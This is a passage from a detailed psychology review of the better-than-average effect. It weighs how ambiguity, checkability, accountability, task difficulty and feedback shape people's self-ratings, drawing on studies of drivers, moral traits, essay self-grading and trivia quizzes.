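Klein and Buckingham (2002) describe a similarly limited motive in *Self-Other Biases in Judgments of Ambiguous Performance and Corresponding Ability*. They suggest that people want to see themselves in a positive light but also want their judgments to be rational and defensible. On this view, ambiguity matters because it lets people do both. When a clear standard makes them choose, they mostly settle on the defensible judgment.

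I don't think the results of Logg and colleagues rule out motive as a cause of the better-than-average effect. They do imply that motive is a weaker cause than the usual vanity explanation suggests, and that it depends on raters being able to choose what a trait means. In Benoît and colleagues' betting experiment, telling people that a quiz measured intelligence did not make them bet on themselves more. This fits, because people have little freedom to choose what counts towards a quiz score.

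More recent evidence still supports a role for motive. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, followed the same people across several domains and over time, and concluded that overconfidence is a stable trait with both motivated and cognitive sources. But they studied why some people are more overconfident than others, and a motive could explain those differences without explaining why the average person rates herself so highly.

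### Driving, where everyone can watch

In Svenson's 1981 study, 93% of the Americans put their driving skill in the top half, even though people drive in public most days and get feedback from passengers and other drivers. According to Moore, only 68% of the Swedes put theirs in the top half. Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain that gap, because "skilful" is presumably about as vague in Sweden as in the United States.

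Roy and Liersch, in *I am a better driver than you think* (2013), asked whether drivers realise that others might not share their opinion of their own driving. In four experiments, more than 600 students at the University of California, San Diego, rated their driving as a percentile and estimated the percentile others would give them. In the first experiment, the 88 students put themselves at the 70th percentile on average and expected others to put them at the 65th. The gap was about the same size in the other three experiments when students rated their driving in general.

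The students also ranked seven driving skills, such as alertness, braking and signalling, by importance, first by their own standards and then as they thought other people would rank them. The two rankings correlated at only 0.56. The students then rated themselves on each skill from 0 to 100. They averaged 81 on the skill they considered most important and 63 on the one they considered least important. When Roy and Liersch used the order that the students attributed to other people, the difference shrank to four points (76 against 72). The students thus seemed to believe that they drove better by their own definition of good driving than by the one they thought other people held.

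In the third experiment, 304 students in three groups rated their driving. The first group got no definition of good driving. The second read a ten-point list from the National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, and the third read the same list with an instruction to base their ratings on it.

| Condition | Own percentile | Percentile expected from others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 72.4 | 67.0 | 5.4 |
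| Definition shown | 71.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to use the definition | 69.3 | 68.0 | 1.3 |

Showing people an expert definition barely narrowed the gap, which suggests that they knew of other definitions and preferred their own. Telling them to use the expert definition closed most of the gap, so differing definitions probably explain why drivers expect others to disagree with them.

Differing definitions don't explain why the ratings are so high. When everyone used the same definition, students still placed themselves at the 69th percentile on average, and the drop of 3.1 points from the first group was not statistically significant. Given the spread of the answers, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a rise of 2 points to a drop of about 8. The first group's average was 22 points above the middle, so even a drop of 8 points would remove little more than a third of the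 excess.

In Roy and Liersch's second experiment, students who rated their general driving averaged 66.6, and students who rated one of seven specific driving skills averaged 63.8, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Behavioral Scientist describes a stronger effect of clear standards, reporting that overplacement "reduced substantially" in a study where people rated specific skills instead of driving in general. It lists the same seven skills that Roy and Liersch used.

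Koppel and colleagues' study of drivers raises a similar doubt about the role of ambiguity. When the scale offered a middle option, more drivers claimed to be in the upper half for safety than for skill. Safety seems the narrower idea, so if ambiguity raises self-ratings, the higher share should have been for skill.

The ambiguity account can still be defended. "Alertness" is a vague word, and a driver given a list of ten good behaviours can still focus on the ones she is best at. An expert's list may also be easier to live up to than a stranger's, since most people think they do what a safety council recommends. That could be why ratings fell in the 1989 study and barely moved in this one. The students may also really have been good drivers. Roy and Liersch did not measure how well anyone drove, and they note that most people may be competent while a few are terrible. That would justify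 the students' ratings only if they were comparing themselves with the mean rather than the median.

Roy and Liersch suggest that feedback teaches drivers what other people value, which would explain why the students expected some disagreement. It doesn't necessarily teach them that they are worse drivers than they thought. When someone honks, a fast driver can conclude that the other driver is timid, and a cautious driver can conclude that the other driver is reckless. The usual week without an accident teaches neither of them much. A driver may even accept a bad result without changing her opinion of herself. Klein and Buckingham report that people readily admit to having performed worse than others but play down what this implies about their underlying ability.

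Drivers receive plenty of feedback, but there is no agreed definition of good driving to judge it against. Driving therefore isn't a clean counterexample to the claim about feedback visibility.

### Whether better by one's own definition is a mistake

In an example from Behavioral Scientist, Moore's father thought caution was the most important quality in a driver, while Moore's son values quick reactions and brakes later than his grandfather would have liked.

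If two drivers each claim to be the better driver, and each means only better by his own definition, neither is wrong or self-enhancing. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman concede in a footnote that the above-average effect does not by itself show bias. They argue that the trouble starts when people use their private definitions to judge others. A manager who counts only her own strengths as leadership could have a defensible view of herself but still rate her staff unfairly, and she may promote people who resemble her over better candidates.

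Many drivers seem to understand that their definition of good driving is one of several. In the last experiment by Roy and Liersch, 80 students said whether their own rating, the one they expected from others, or both reflected their true ability. Of the 44 who expected others to rate them lower, only 20 thought that they alone were right. Another 17 said that both ratings were correct, which makes little sense if there is one true ranking of drivers but is reasonable if there are several. The remaining 7 thought the others were right, which is odd because they had rated themselves higher.

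This tolerance has limits, because some definitions are worse than others. Roy and Liersch mention a study that logged 3.2 traffic signal violations an hour at 19 American intersections. Some of those drivers may have seen getting through a red light unharmed as a sign of skill. They could be well above average by that definition, but an insurer would still be right to charge them more.

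## Traits that others can check

If people avoid boasts that others could disprove, they should exaggerate their kindness more than their driving record, because insurers can look up accidents but nobody keeps a record of kind acts. This should hold even when everyone agrees on what kindness is. Much of the evidence for this prediction comes from comparing morality with intelligence, since schools test intelligence for years and hardly anyone tests honesty.

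### Better, but not smarter

In the first of three studies in *On Being Better but not Smarter than Others*, Allison, Messick and Goethals (1989) asked people to list things that they or other people did. Participants attributed more good and intelligent acts to themselves than to others, and fewer bad and unintelligent ones. The difference was larger for good and bad acts than for intelligent and unintelligent ones.

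Counting the acts on a list gives holding a door open the same weight as rescuing a drowning child, so it matters how common each act is. In the second study, a new group of people judged how often each act occurs. They thought the good acts people had claimed for themselves were more frequent than those people had credited to others, but they saw no such difference for intelligent acts. A third study found the same pattern with another method. People thought they were more likely than their peers to behave morally, but no more likely to do something intellectual.

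People tend to consider themselves more honest than others but not necessarily more intelligent. Psychologists call this the Muhammad Ali effect, after the boxer, who is supposed to have said on failing an army aptitude test that he had only claimed to be the greatest, not the smartest. Van Lange (1991), in *Being Better but Not Smarter than Others*, looked for the effect in how people judge interpersonal behaviour. In 1998, he and Constantine Sedikides reported it among Dutch participants.

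Allison and colleagues propose that a quality's publicity, specificity and objectivity limit how highly people can think of themselves. Roughly, a quality is public if other people can see it, specific if it refers to particular behaviour, and objective if something other than opinion settles who has it. An anonymous gift to charity is specific and objective but not public. A joke told at a party is public, but whether it was funny is a matter of opinion.

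Publicity and objectivity together are nearly the same as checkability, because an outsider needs both something to observe and a standard to judge it by. Specificity is closer to the opposite of ambiguity. Intelligence probably ranks above morality on all three, at least for people who have spent years at school, so the three studies support the proposal as a whole but can't show which part of it explains the results.

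People also have more control over their honesty than over their intelligence. They can decide to return a lost wallet but not to be good at algebra. Someone who says she would return the wallet is partly stating an intention, which may well be sincere. People may also care more about being good than about being clever. Comparing the two traits can't separate these explanations from the fear of exposure.

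### Personality traits and abilities

Zell and colleagues found a higher average effect size for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), which looks like the same pattern on a larger scale. Under their most severe assumption about publication bias, the figure for abilities falls to 0.09. If journals did suppress that many weak results, people may barely overrate their abilities.

Outsiders can generally check abilities more easily than traits, but the two also differ in other ways. People can more easily define trait words such as "considerate" in their own way. They receive marks and scores for many abilities but almost none for their personalities. Many abilities are also difficult, while most people can manage to be polite. Researchers also study the two differently. Trait studies often use long lists of adjectives (154 in one early case), and Zell and colleagues found larger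 effects in studies that asked about many qualities than in those that asked about few.

Traits and abilities both vary in how easily others can check them. Anyone with a watch can check punctuality, a trait on which Dunning's participants showed no discernible bias. Teaching is an ability that is hard to check, and nearly all the Nebraska professors claimed to be above average at it.

Heck, Brown and Chabris (2024), in *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures*, found that people did not inflate their social skills on average. This is surprising because outsiders have no obvious way to test social skill. The researchers asked 505 Americans how strongly they agreed that they had better social skills than the average person. The average answer was 2.9 on a five-point scale, slightly on the modest side of neutral, and a third agreed.

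Most of those who agreed were wrong, since only 37% of them scored above the median on three tests of social intelligence, which included identifying emotions from pictures of faces. Across the whole sample, self-ratings correlated at −0.26 with test scores, so people who rated their social skills higher tended to score lower. A second, preregistered study showed the same pattern for social skills but not for general intelligence.

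These results suggest that people know little about their social skills, not that they overrate them as a group. However, participants in the first study rated themselves after taking the tests, which may have led some of them to rate themselves lower. People who claimed good social skills also did slightly worse on vocabulary questions and visual puzzles, so the cause of their mistake may have had little to do with social skills in particular.

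### How much moral superiority people can defend

A woman who rates her own honesty 6 out of 7 and the average person's 5 isn't necessarily flattering herself, because a cautious guess about strangers should lie closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to separate the part of such gaps that caution justifies from the part it doesn't.

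Participants in an online study rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and rated how socially desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality (such as "honest" and "manipulative"), ten concerned agency, meaning competence and drive ("hard working", "illogical"), and ten concerned sociability ("warm", "rude"). The main analysis covered 270 people.

The calculation has three steps, which are easiest to follow for the moral traits:

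1. Tappin and McKay measured how steeply people's ratings rose with the desirability of a trait. When desirability rose by one point, self-ratings rose by 0.76 points on average, but ratings of the average person rose by only 0.21. The gap between these slopes is the ordinary better-than-average effect.
2. They then worked out how well each person's self-ratings predicted the average self-ratings of the whole group. For moral traits this coefficient was 0.85, which means that people described themselves in very similar ways. Someone who knew this could have used herself as a good guide to others.
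3. Finally, they asked what slope of self-ratings would have justified the low ratings that people gave to others. The answer is 0.21 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.25. The rest of the 0.76 is the indefensible part.

| Traits | Slope for oneself | Slope for the average person | Slope for oneself that people could defend | Indefensible part | People with an indefensible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 90% |
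| Agency | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 50% |

(The indefensible part can differ by 0.01 from the slopes shown because of rounding.)

By this measure, people's sense of superiority is least justified for morality. Caution accounts for less than a tenth of the moral gap, about a seventh of the agency gap and all of the sociability gap. This ranking does not depend on how similar people were in each domain. If we use sociability's coefficient of 0.52 for all three, the indefensible part is still 0.36 for morality, 0.30 for agency and around zero for sociability.

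However, the difference between morality and agency was small, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) before any conservative adjustment. On the seven-point scale, these participants also rated themselves 1.71 points less "unintelligent" than the average person, a larger gap than the 1.49 points they claimed for honesty. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the Muhammad Ali effect.

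"Indefensible" here also means only that people's ratings of themselves and others are inconsistent. The method doesn't show which ratings are wrong. If nearly everyone is honest, the self-ratings are accurate and people are too cynical about others. Tappin and McKay suggest one reason they might be: trusting a dishonest stranger may do more harm than distrusting an honest one, so it can be sensible to assume that strangers are only moderately honest.

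To find out whether people overrate their own morality, researchers have to compare what people say they would do with what they actually do. *Publications*, Van Lange's annotated list of his work, summarises one such experiment, which he published with Piero Bocchiaro and Philip Zimbardo in 2012. An experimenter asked participants to lie to their friends to recruit them for a plainly unethical study. About 75% obeyed, and fewer than 10% reported the plan to an ethics committee. In a separate sample, only 4% thought they would obey, and 64.5% thought they would report it.

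People in that second sample also predicted that 37% of their fellow students would report the plan. They were too optimistic about themselves by about 55 percentage points and about others by about 27. About half of their error about themselves probably reflects ignorance of how readily people obey, and the other half looks like self-enhancement.

Differences in how people define a trait can't easily explain these predictions, because everyone was asked about the same two acts. Nobody in the second sample was going to face the choice, so their predictions couldn't be checked against what they did. This is consistent with the idea that people inflate what others can't check, but a test of that idea would need some people to expect a check and others not to.

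### Having to defend a grade

*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) came closer to such a test, using an essay instead of a moral trait. Students at the University of North Carolina wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded their own essays on five qualities, including clarity, style and logic. Before grading, some students learned that they would explain and defend every grade in a ten-minute conversation with someone presented as a doctoral student with several awards for writing and teaching. The others learned that their grades would be anonymous.

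The researchers turned the letter grades into numbers, with nine steps in the first experiment and eleven in the next two. In the third experiment, the essay was about Saturn, and an extra group had to defend their grades in writing but anonymously. The average grades were:

| Experiment | Students | Did not have to defend grades | Had to defend grades by name | Had to defend grades anonymously |
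|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 6.82 | 6.31 | – |
| 2 | 82 | 9.43 | 7.71 | – |
| 3 | 150 | 8.27 | 7.21 | 7.94 |

The students who expected to defend their grades in person graded themselves lower every time. The first result was borderline, but the second was very large. On an eleven-step scale from F to A, the second was the difference between slightly above a B+ and slightly below a B.

Checkability alone doesn't explain the second experiment's results. Becker was going to see the essays and grades in both groups, and so could have spotted an inflated grade in either. The groups differed in whether Becker could connect the grade to the student and make the student defend it. Students who were told that Becker was a high school senior graded themselves higher than those who expected an expert (8.93 against 8.25), but having to defend the grade lowered it by a similar amount for either reader.

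The third experiment supports the same interpretation. Students who had to defend their grades anonymously did not differ significantly from those who had nothing to defend. People seem to moderate their claims when an exaggeration could embarrass them personally, not merely when someone could discover the exaggeration.

I would be a little careful with the anonymous group. Of the 49 who answered a question about whether they would have to defend their grades, 21 wrongly thought they would not, compared with 5 of 45 in the named group. Some students in the anonymous group may therefore have graded themselves highly because they misunderstood the instructions. Sedikides and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for the answers to this question, which helps but can't fully rule out this explanation.

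The fourth experiment, with 115 students, varied whether Becker had a reputation for judging people harshly or for not judging them at all. The researchers concluded that being identifiable lowers self-ratings because people expect to be evaluated and start thinking about their weaknesses. If so, the students weren't just being polite, since someone who has been thinking about the flaws in her argument may really think less of her essay.

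But the grades can't show what students privately believed, as the researchers acknowledge. A student could think her essay deserved an A and write down a B to avoid an awkward conversation. The researchers also compared the groups only with each other, not with an independent mark for each essay, so we know that accountable students gave themselves lower grades but not whether those grades were more accurate. Accountability may have corrected grades that were too generous, or made accurate grades too harsh.

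The students did not compare themselves with their peers, so accountability may have lowered the grades they gave themselves without weakening their belief that they were above average.

### Importance or checkability

People may overrate their own morality because it matters most to them, which is the main objection to the idea that they do so because others can't easily check it. Most people would rather be bad at chess than dishonest. If they overrate themselves on whatever they care about, they would claim to be more moral than others even if everyone could see how moral they were.

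The essay experiments provide some evidence that importance is not the whole explanation. In the second and third, students said writing well was fairly important to them, and the groups did not differ significantly on this. Students who had to defend their self-grades still gave themselves lower ones. Accountability can therefore change self-ratings without changing importance, but we cannot tell from a writing exercise how much of the inflation in moral self-ratings comes from the importance of morality.

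Tappin and McKay's ratings allow a rough comparison of traits that people find about equally desirable. Desirability is a reasonable substitute for personal importance, although someone can admire creativity without caring whether she is creative.

| Trait | Desirability (1–7) | How far people put themselves above the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6.55 | 1.49 |
| Hard working | 6.54 | 1.27 |
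| Respectful | 6.52 | 1.33 |
| Fair | 6.51 | 1.43 |
| Competent | 6.48 | 1.40 |
| Cooperative | 6.41 | 0.86 |
| Warm | 6.41 | 0.65 |
| Knowledgeable | 6.37 | 1.39 |

Among the five most desirable traits in the table, the average gap is 1.42 for the three moral ones and 1.34 for the other two. Matching for desirability thus reduces morality's lead over agency to about 0.08 points, from about 0.22 across all ten traits in each group. This favours the objection. People may rate themselves slightly more favourably on morality than on competence mainly because they value it slightly more.

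Neither explanation accounts for the difference between warmth and knowledge. People consider the two almost equally desirable, and knowledge is far easier to test. Checkability therefore predicts more inflation for warmth, but the gap for knowledge was more than twice as large. Perhaps friends and colleagues notice coldness immediately, even if they can't prove it, while ignorance can go unnoticed for years. Warmth would then be public but not objective, in Allison and colleagues' terms, and being public might matter more than being objective. This is a guess made after seeing the results, however, and the gaps aren't adjusted for the caution that explains all of the inflation in sociability.

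If people inflate their morality because their self-worth depends on it, we might expect those who inflate it most to have the highest self-esteem. Tappin and McKay found no such relationship for the indefensible part of moral superiority (r = −0.02), although they found one for agency (0.30) and sociability (0.25). This does not rule out the importance explanation, because people with low self-esteem may also exaggerate their virtue to make up for what they think they lack elsewhere.

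Importance and checkability may also work together. Logg and colleagues found that motivation raised people's claims mainly when the quality was vague, and it could have a similar effect when the quality is hard to check. To separate importance from checkability, researchers could give everyone the same definition of honesty, ask how much honesty matters to them, and tell a random half that their ratings will be compared with a later test of whether they cheat. If importance alone inflates the ratings, this warning should not change them.

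Even a public check on a trait may leave room for self-enhancement. Tappin and McKay cite research in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people. A conviction is a very public judgment, but it concerns particular acts. A prisoner can accept that he committed the crime and still believe he is more loyal, generous or honest with his friends than most people outside prison.

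## Task difficulty as a rival explanation

Outsiders can't easily check whether someone is honest, but being honest is also fairly easy. Most people can tell the truth most of the time, while few can do advanced algebra. Qualities compared for their visibility often differ in difficulty too, so difficulty may explain some of the pattern that psychologists attribute to visibility.

Kruger (1999), in *Lake Wobegon be gone!*, asked 37 Cornell students to compare themselves with their classmates on eight skills. They answered in percentiles, where 50 is the middle. On average, they put themselves above the middle for four easy skills and well below it for three of four hard ones. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who compared themselves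 with other workers there. The main analysis had 240 people rating the original skills, 225 rating easier versions of them and 226 rating harder versions. The average percentiles were:

| Skill | 1999, original | 2022, original | 2022, easier | 2022, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 55.8 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 40.6 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 48.9 |
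| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 | 59.7 | 40.8 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 41.9 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 39.7 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 | 49.6 | 45.4 |

In the 1999 study, difficulty and self-rated percentile correlated at −0.96 across the eight skills. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kruger measured difficulty by asking 39 other students how skilled they were and reversing their answers. A skill counted as hard if these students thought they were bad at it, so it is not surprising that participants also ranked themselves low on it. Korbmacher and colleagues asked people directly how difficult each skill was, and the correlation was still −0.85.

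The easier and harder versions provide better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People asked about driving an automatic car in their own country put themselves at the 66th percentile, while those asked about driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road, put themselves at the 41st. Other road users can watch both kinds of driving, so visibility doesn't easily explain the difference. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain it either, since people found the two sets of skills about equally ambiguous.

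Some results don't fit the difficulty explanation. People considered saving money harder than telling jokes (6.6 against 6.1 out of 10), but they ranked themselves ten points higher at saving. They ranked themselves almost the same at saving 20% of their income as at saving 3%. They also ranked themselves higher at juggling four balls than at plain "juggling", although they rated four balls slightly harder. Perhaps four-ball juggling seemed less daunting in a list where every task was hard.

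Zell and colleagues found the same reversal in seven samples that rated both easy and hard abilities, with an average effect size of 1.10 for the easy abilities and −0.52 for the hard ones. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 86% of people put themselves above the midpoint for the easy abilities and 30% for the hard ones. Seven samples are few, and researchers who want to compare easy and hard abilities tend to pick clear examples of each. But the contrast suggests the average effect size for abilities in general (0.51) depends heavily on which abilities researchers choose. It would have been lower, and possibly negative, if they had studied more skills like juggling.

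### Neglecting everyone else

Kruger explains the reversal by egocentric weighting, the neglect of other people's ability that Dunning and his co-authors illustrate with cycling and juggling. Suppose that a woman rates abilities out of 10, with 5 as the middle, and gives other people's ability half as much weight as her own:

comparison = (own ability − 5) − ½ × (others' ability − 5)

If she and everyone else score 8 at cycling, the correct answer is 0, but her answer is 3 − 1.5, or +1.5, so she thinks she is better than average. If they all score 2 at juggling, her answer is −3 + 1.5, or −1.5, so she thinks she is worse than average. Both times she judges everyone's ability correctly, and her only mistake is in comparing them.

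The replication supports this account. For the original skills, people ranked themselves about seven percentile points higher for each extra point of ability they gave themselves, and less than half a percentile point lower for each extra point they gave others. Once Korbmacher and colleagues allowed for these ratings, difficulty no longer predicted how people ranked themselves, as we should expect if difficulty matters mainly by making people good or bad at something. In the easier and harder versions, difficulty did have a small additional effect.

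People's ratings were also inconsistent in the way egocentric weighting predicts. Across the original skills, they rated their own ability at 6.0 on average and other people's at 6.2, yet placed themselves at the 53rd percentile.

However, the difference in weights may exaggerate how much people neglect others. Ratings of other people are often rough guesses, and a rough guess predicts poorly even if the rater takes it seriously. *When good = better than average* notes, in its account of differential weighting, that information about oneself is often more reliable. Relying on it more can therefore be sensible.

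Egocentric weighting also can't fully explain the better-than-average effect. As Zell and colleagues point out, the effect remains when people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, which don't require them to compare the two.

### Guessing one's own score and other people's

Moore and Healy offer an explanation that also works for separate ratings. For example, a student about to take a ten-question quiz might expect everyone, herself included, to score 5. This expectation is her prior. After the quiz, she has a feeling that she scored 8, but she hasn't seen her mark. Since her feeling may be wrong, she guesses that her score is between 5 and 8.

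She knows even less about the others. She may have done well because the quiz was easy, in which case they probably did too. But she may instead have been good at it or lucky, and then her score is no evidence of theirs. Her guess about their scores should therefore stay closer to 5 than her guess about her own.

In the model, a student's score is *S* + *L*, where *S* is the average score on the quiz and *L* is how far she is above or below it. Her feeling about her score is *S* + *L* + *E*, where *E* is the error in that feeling. If *v* stands for how much each of these varies (its variance), her best guesses are:

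own score = 5 + (*v*S + *v*L) / (*v*S + *v*L + *v*E) × (feeling − 5)

others' score = 5 + *v*S / (*v*S + *v*L + *v*E) × (feeling − 5)

(In the article, the formula for one's own score mistakenly uses the weight that belongs to other people's scores, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

If the three variances are equal, the student moves two-thirds of the way from 5 towards her feeling when guessing her own score, and one-third of the way when guessing other people's. For an average student whose feeling is accurate, the results are:

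| Quiz | True average | Guess for herself | Guess for others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 7 | 6 | −1 | +1 |
| As expected | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 |

Because she is average, her overplacement is her guess of her own score minus her guess of others' scores. She errs in opposite directions about her score and her placement. On the easy quiz she underrates herself but underrates others more, so she thinks she beat them. She overrates everyone on the hard quiz, others more than herself, and so thinks they beat her.

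Moore and Healy apply the same reasoning to risk. Smokers overestimate their chances of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. A researcher could call them pessimists or optimists, depending on whether she asked them to estimate their own risk or to compare it with that of other smokers.

The model implies that making results visible could increase or reduce overplacement, depending on whose results people see. Suppose the student sees her mark of 8 on the easy quiz but not anyone else's. She no longer underestimates her score, but her best guess for the others is only 6.5, so her overplacement rises from 1 point to 1.5. It disappears only if she also sees how the others did.

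The model also gives a reason to doubt that self-enhancement explains the overplacement Benoît and colleagues found on easy quizzes. Students who found the questions easy may have credited their own ability, without realising how easy everyone else would find them. If a general self-enhancement motive caused the overplacement, students should overplace themselves on hard quizzes too.

At least one very hard quiz had the opposite result. Moore and Healy cite a 2003 study in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. Unless ties were very common, the average should have been close to 50%, because one student in each pair would win.

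### Experiments with easy and hard tasks

To test the model, Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, the students guessed their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, rather than that of an "average student". The researchers paid them both for doing well and for guessing accurately.

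Before the quizzes, the students expected an average of 5.36 for themselves and exactly the same for the other person. The results after the quizzes, but before anyone had seen the answers, were:

| Quiz | Average score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

Students' errors in estimating their scores and their rank both changed direction as the model predicts. Across the 18 quizzes, the two errors correlated at −0.64, so students tended to rank themselves too low on the quizzes where they most overestimated their scores. Within a single quiz, however, the correlation was positive (0.29), because students who overestimate their own scores also tend to rank themselves too high.

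The guesses students made before the quizzes are hard to reconcile with the idea that people overrate themselves when they can't yet see their results. The students had no results at that point, but they didn't expect to do better than the others. Trivia fans were probably especially quick to sign up, which should have made overplacement more likely.

After every round, the students saw their own score and percentile and the other person's score, but their errors didn't shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. The model can explain this, because students who learn that the last quiz was hard still don't know how hard the next one will be.

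The hard quizzes were extremely hard, which may have exaggerated the errors. If a student got nothing right, any error in guessing her score must be an overestimate. Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed studies of two-choice general knowledge questions and found that the link between difficulty and overconfidence nearly vanished once they controlled for this kind of statistical artefact. Their review concerns how sure people are of their own answers rather than how they rank themselves, but the same limit applies to guesses about other people's scores, which could be further off because they are less certain.

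In four experiments, Grieco and Hogarth found that Moore and Healy's model correctly predicted how people estimated their own performance. But when people placed themselves relative to others on a mix of easy and hard tasks, they showed no overconfidence, and they became extremely underconfident when choosing between several alternatives. The model's account of overplacement is therefore less well supported than its account of overestimation.

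Logg and colleagues found that difficulty affected self-ratings more consistently than motivation did. They tested the effect of how difficult it was to possess a desirable trait in Experiment 4, and to succeed on maths and logic problems in Experiment 5. Experiment 4 matters for the visibility claim because most research on difficulty concerns skills, while most research on hidden qualities concerns traits. If difficulty affects both, it could explain part of the gap between skills and traits. Still, researchers can probably make a problem harder more easily than they can make someone care about doing well, so a weaker effect of motivation in an experiment doesn't mean that motivation matters less in ordinary life.

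The model also predicts no overplacement or underplacement when luck alone decides the outcome, because nobody then knows more about their own prospects than about anyone else's. According to Moore and Healy, Moore and Cain found in 2007 that people expected to do better than others on easy tasks, worse on hard ones, and about the same when the result depended on chance.

### Where difficulty and visibility disagree

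Qualities can be easy or hard, and their results can be easy or hard to see. This gives four combinations:

| | Results are easy to see | Results are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Riding a bicycle | Being honest in small matters |
| **Hard** | Juggling | Coping with the death of a loved one |

Moore and Small report that people put themselves above the 60th percentile in cycling but below average at coping with grief. This favours difficulty over visibility as an explanation, because cycling is the easier task and anyone can watch it. If visibility alone determined how people rate themselves, they would claim more superiority at coping with grief, whereas difficulty alone would lead them to claim more at cycling.

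Self-ratings within a single skill also fit the difficulty explanation. Moore and Healy cite research in which beginning drivers thought they were worse than average, whereas experienced drivers think they are better. Driving is much harder for beginners than for experienced drivers, though it is just as public.

These comparisons show that visibility isn't the only cause, but they don't refute the visibility claim, which is about qualities of equal difficulty. To test that claim, we have to compare qualities in the same row of the table.

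Among easy qualities, people do claim more superiority when the behaviour is hard to observe. Moore and Healy give honesty as an example of a hidden behaviour and friendliness as a visible one. They accept this finding but don't think it requires a self-enhancement motive. On their account, people know less about how honest others are than about how friendly they are, so their guesses about others' honesty stay closer to their prior. Because honesty is common, those guesses are too low.

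The two explanations make opposite predictions about hard tasks. If people exaggerate because nobody can prove them wrong, they should rate themselves higher when results are hidden than when they are visible. If hidden results only make it harder to know how others perform, people should rate themselves lower when results are hidden, because they won't realise how badly others are doing.

There is little evidence on this. Moore and Healy cite an unpublished 2006 manuscript by Kruger and Savitsky in which the effect of observability reversed for rare behaviours. That supports the information-based explanation. Saving 20% of one's income points the other way, since it is mostly hidden and people still put themselves at the 63rd percentile. However, they considered it only moderately hard.

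Students underplaced themselves on hard trivia quizzes before they had seen any results, which counts against the idea that missing feedback is enough to inflate ratings. But they knew they would soon see the answers and their scores, so the quizzes can't show what people would claim if nobody could ever check. A better experiment would give some people an easy test and others a hard one, and tell only half of each group that someone would compare their claims with their scores.

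### What difficulty leaves unexplained

Some results are hard to explain by task difficulty or a lack of information about others. Zell and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which people compared themselves with an average person. The ratings attributed to that person were ones the participants had earlier given themselves, yet they still rated themselves as better, even though they didn't need to guess how the average person compared.

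The better-than-average effect also varies with culture in a way that task difficulty doesn't predict. In three samples that Zell and colleagues analysed, the effect on individualistic traits, such as independence, was 1.20 for European Americans and 0.41 for East Asians. On collectivistic traits, such as loyalty, it was about the same for both groups (0.96 and 1.03). People may claim more of what their culture values. This explanation is simpler than supposing that independence is harder to achieve in East Asia, but three samples are too few to decide between them.

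Difficulty doesn't explain Tappin and McKay's results for warmth and knowledge either. Being warm is presumably easier than being knowledgeable, yet people claimed more superiority in knowledge.

Moore and Healy acknowledge that motives can affect self-ratings in ways their model doesn't cover. They cite evidence that people lower their predictions of how well they will do on a test as it approaches. The test hasn't become harder, but people will soon find out whether their predictions were right.

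## What happens when people are shown their results

People who have seen their results for years can still overrate themselves. In studies of bridge players, tournament chess players, store managers and truck drivers, all four groups expected to do better than their records justified. If people overrated themselves because their results were hidden, these groups should have shown little inflation.

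### Feedback and accuracy

Much of the evidence that people cite for the benefits of feedback concerns accuracy. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared self-rated ability with test scores, grades or the judgments of teachers and supervisors. The average correlation was 0.29, but it varied widely between abilities:

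| Ability | Meta-analyses | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | 0.63 |
| Academic ability | 7 | 0.33 |
| Intellectual ability | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sports ability | 2 | 0.31 |
| Vocational skills | 6 | 0.26 |
| Medical skills | 1 | 0.22 |
| Memory | 1 | 0.15 |
| Nonverbal skills | 1 | 0.09 |

(The other two meta-analyses covered self-rated knowledge and a mixture of abilities.)

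Zell and Krizan attribute the two extremes to feedback. Speakers soon notice whether other people understand them. People who guess from a stranger's gaze that he is lying seldom find out whether they were right, so they may never learn how good they are at such guesses.

This is a reasonable inference, but Zell and Krizan did not measure how much feedback people had received. Each extreme also rests on a single meta-analysis. Researchers usually measure language competence with objective tests, such as vocabulary tests, which contain less error than a supervisor's opinion and so produce higher correlations. The correlation for sport, where results are constant and public, was slightly lower than for schoolwork and only slightly higher than for vocational skills. These differences are much smaller than the one between athletics and managerial competence in the *Scientific American* article.

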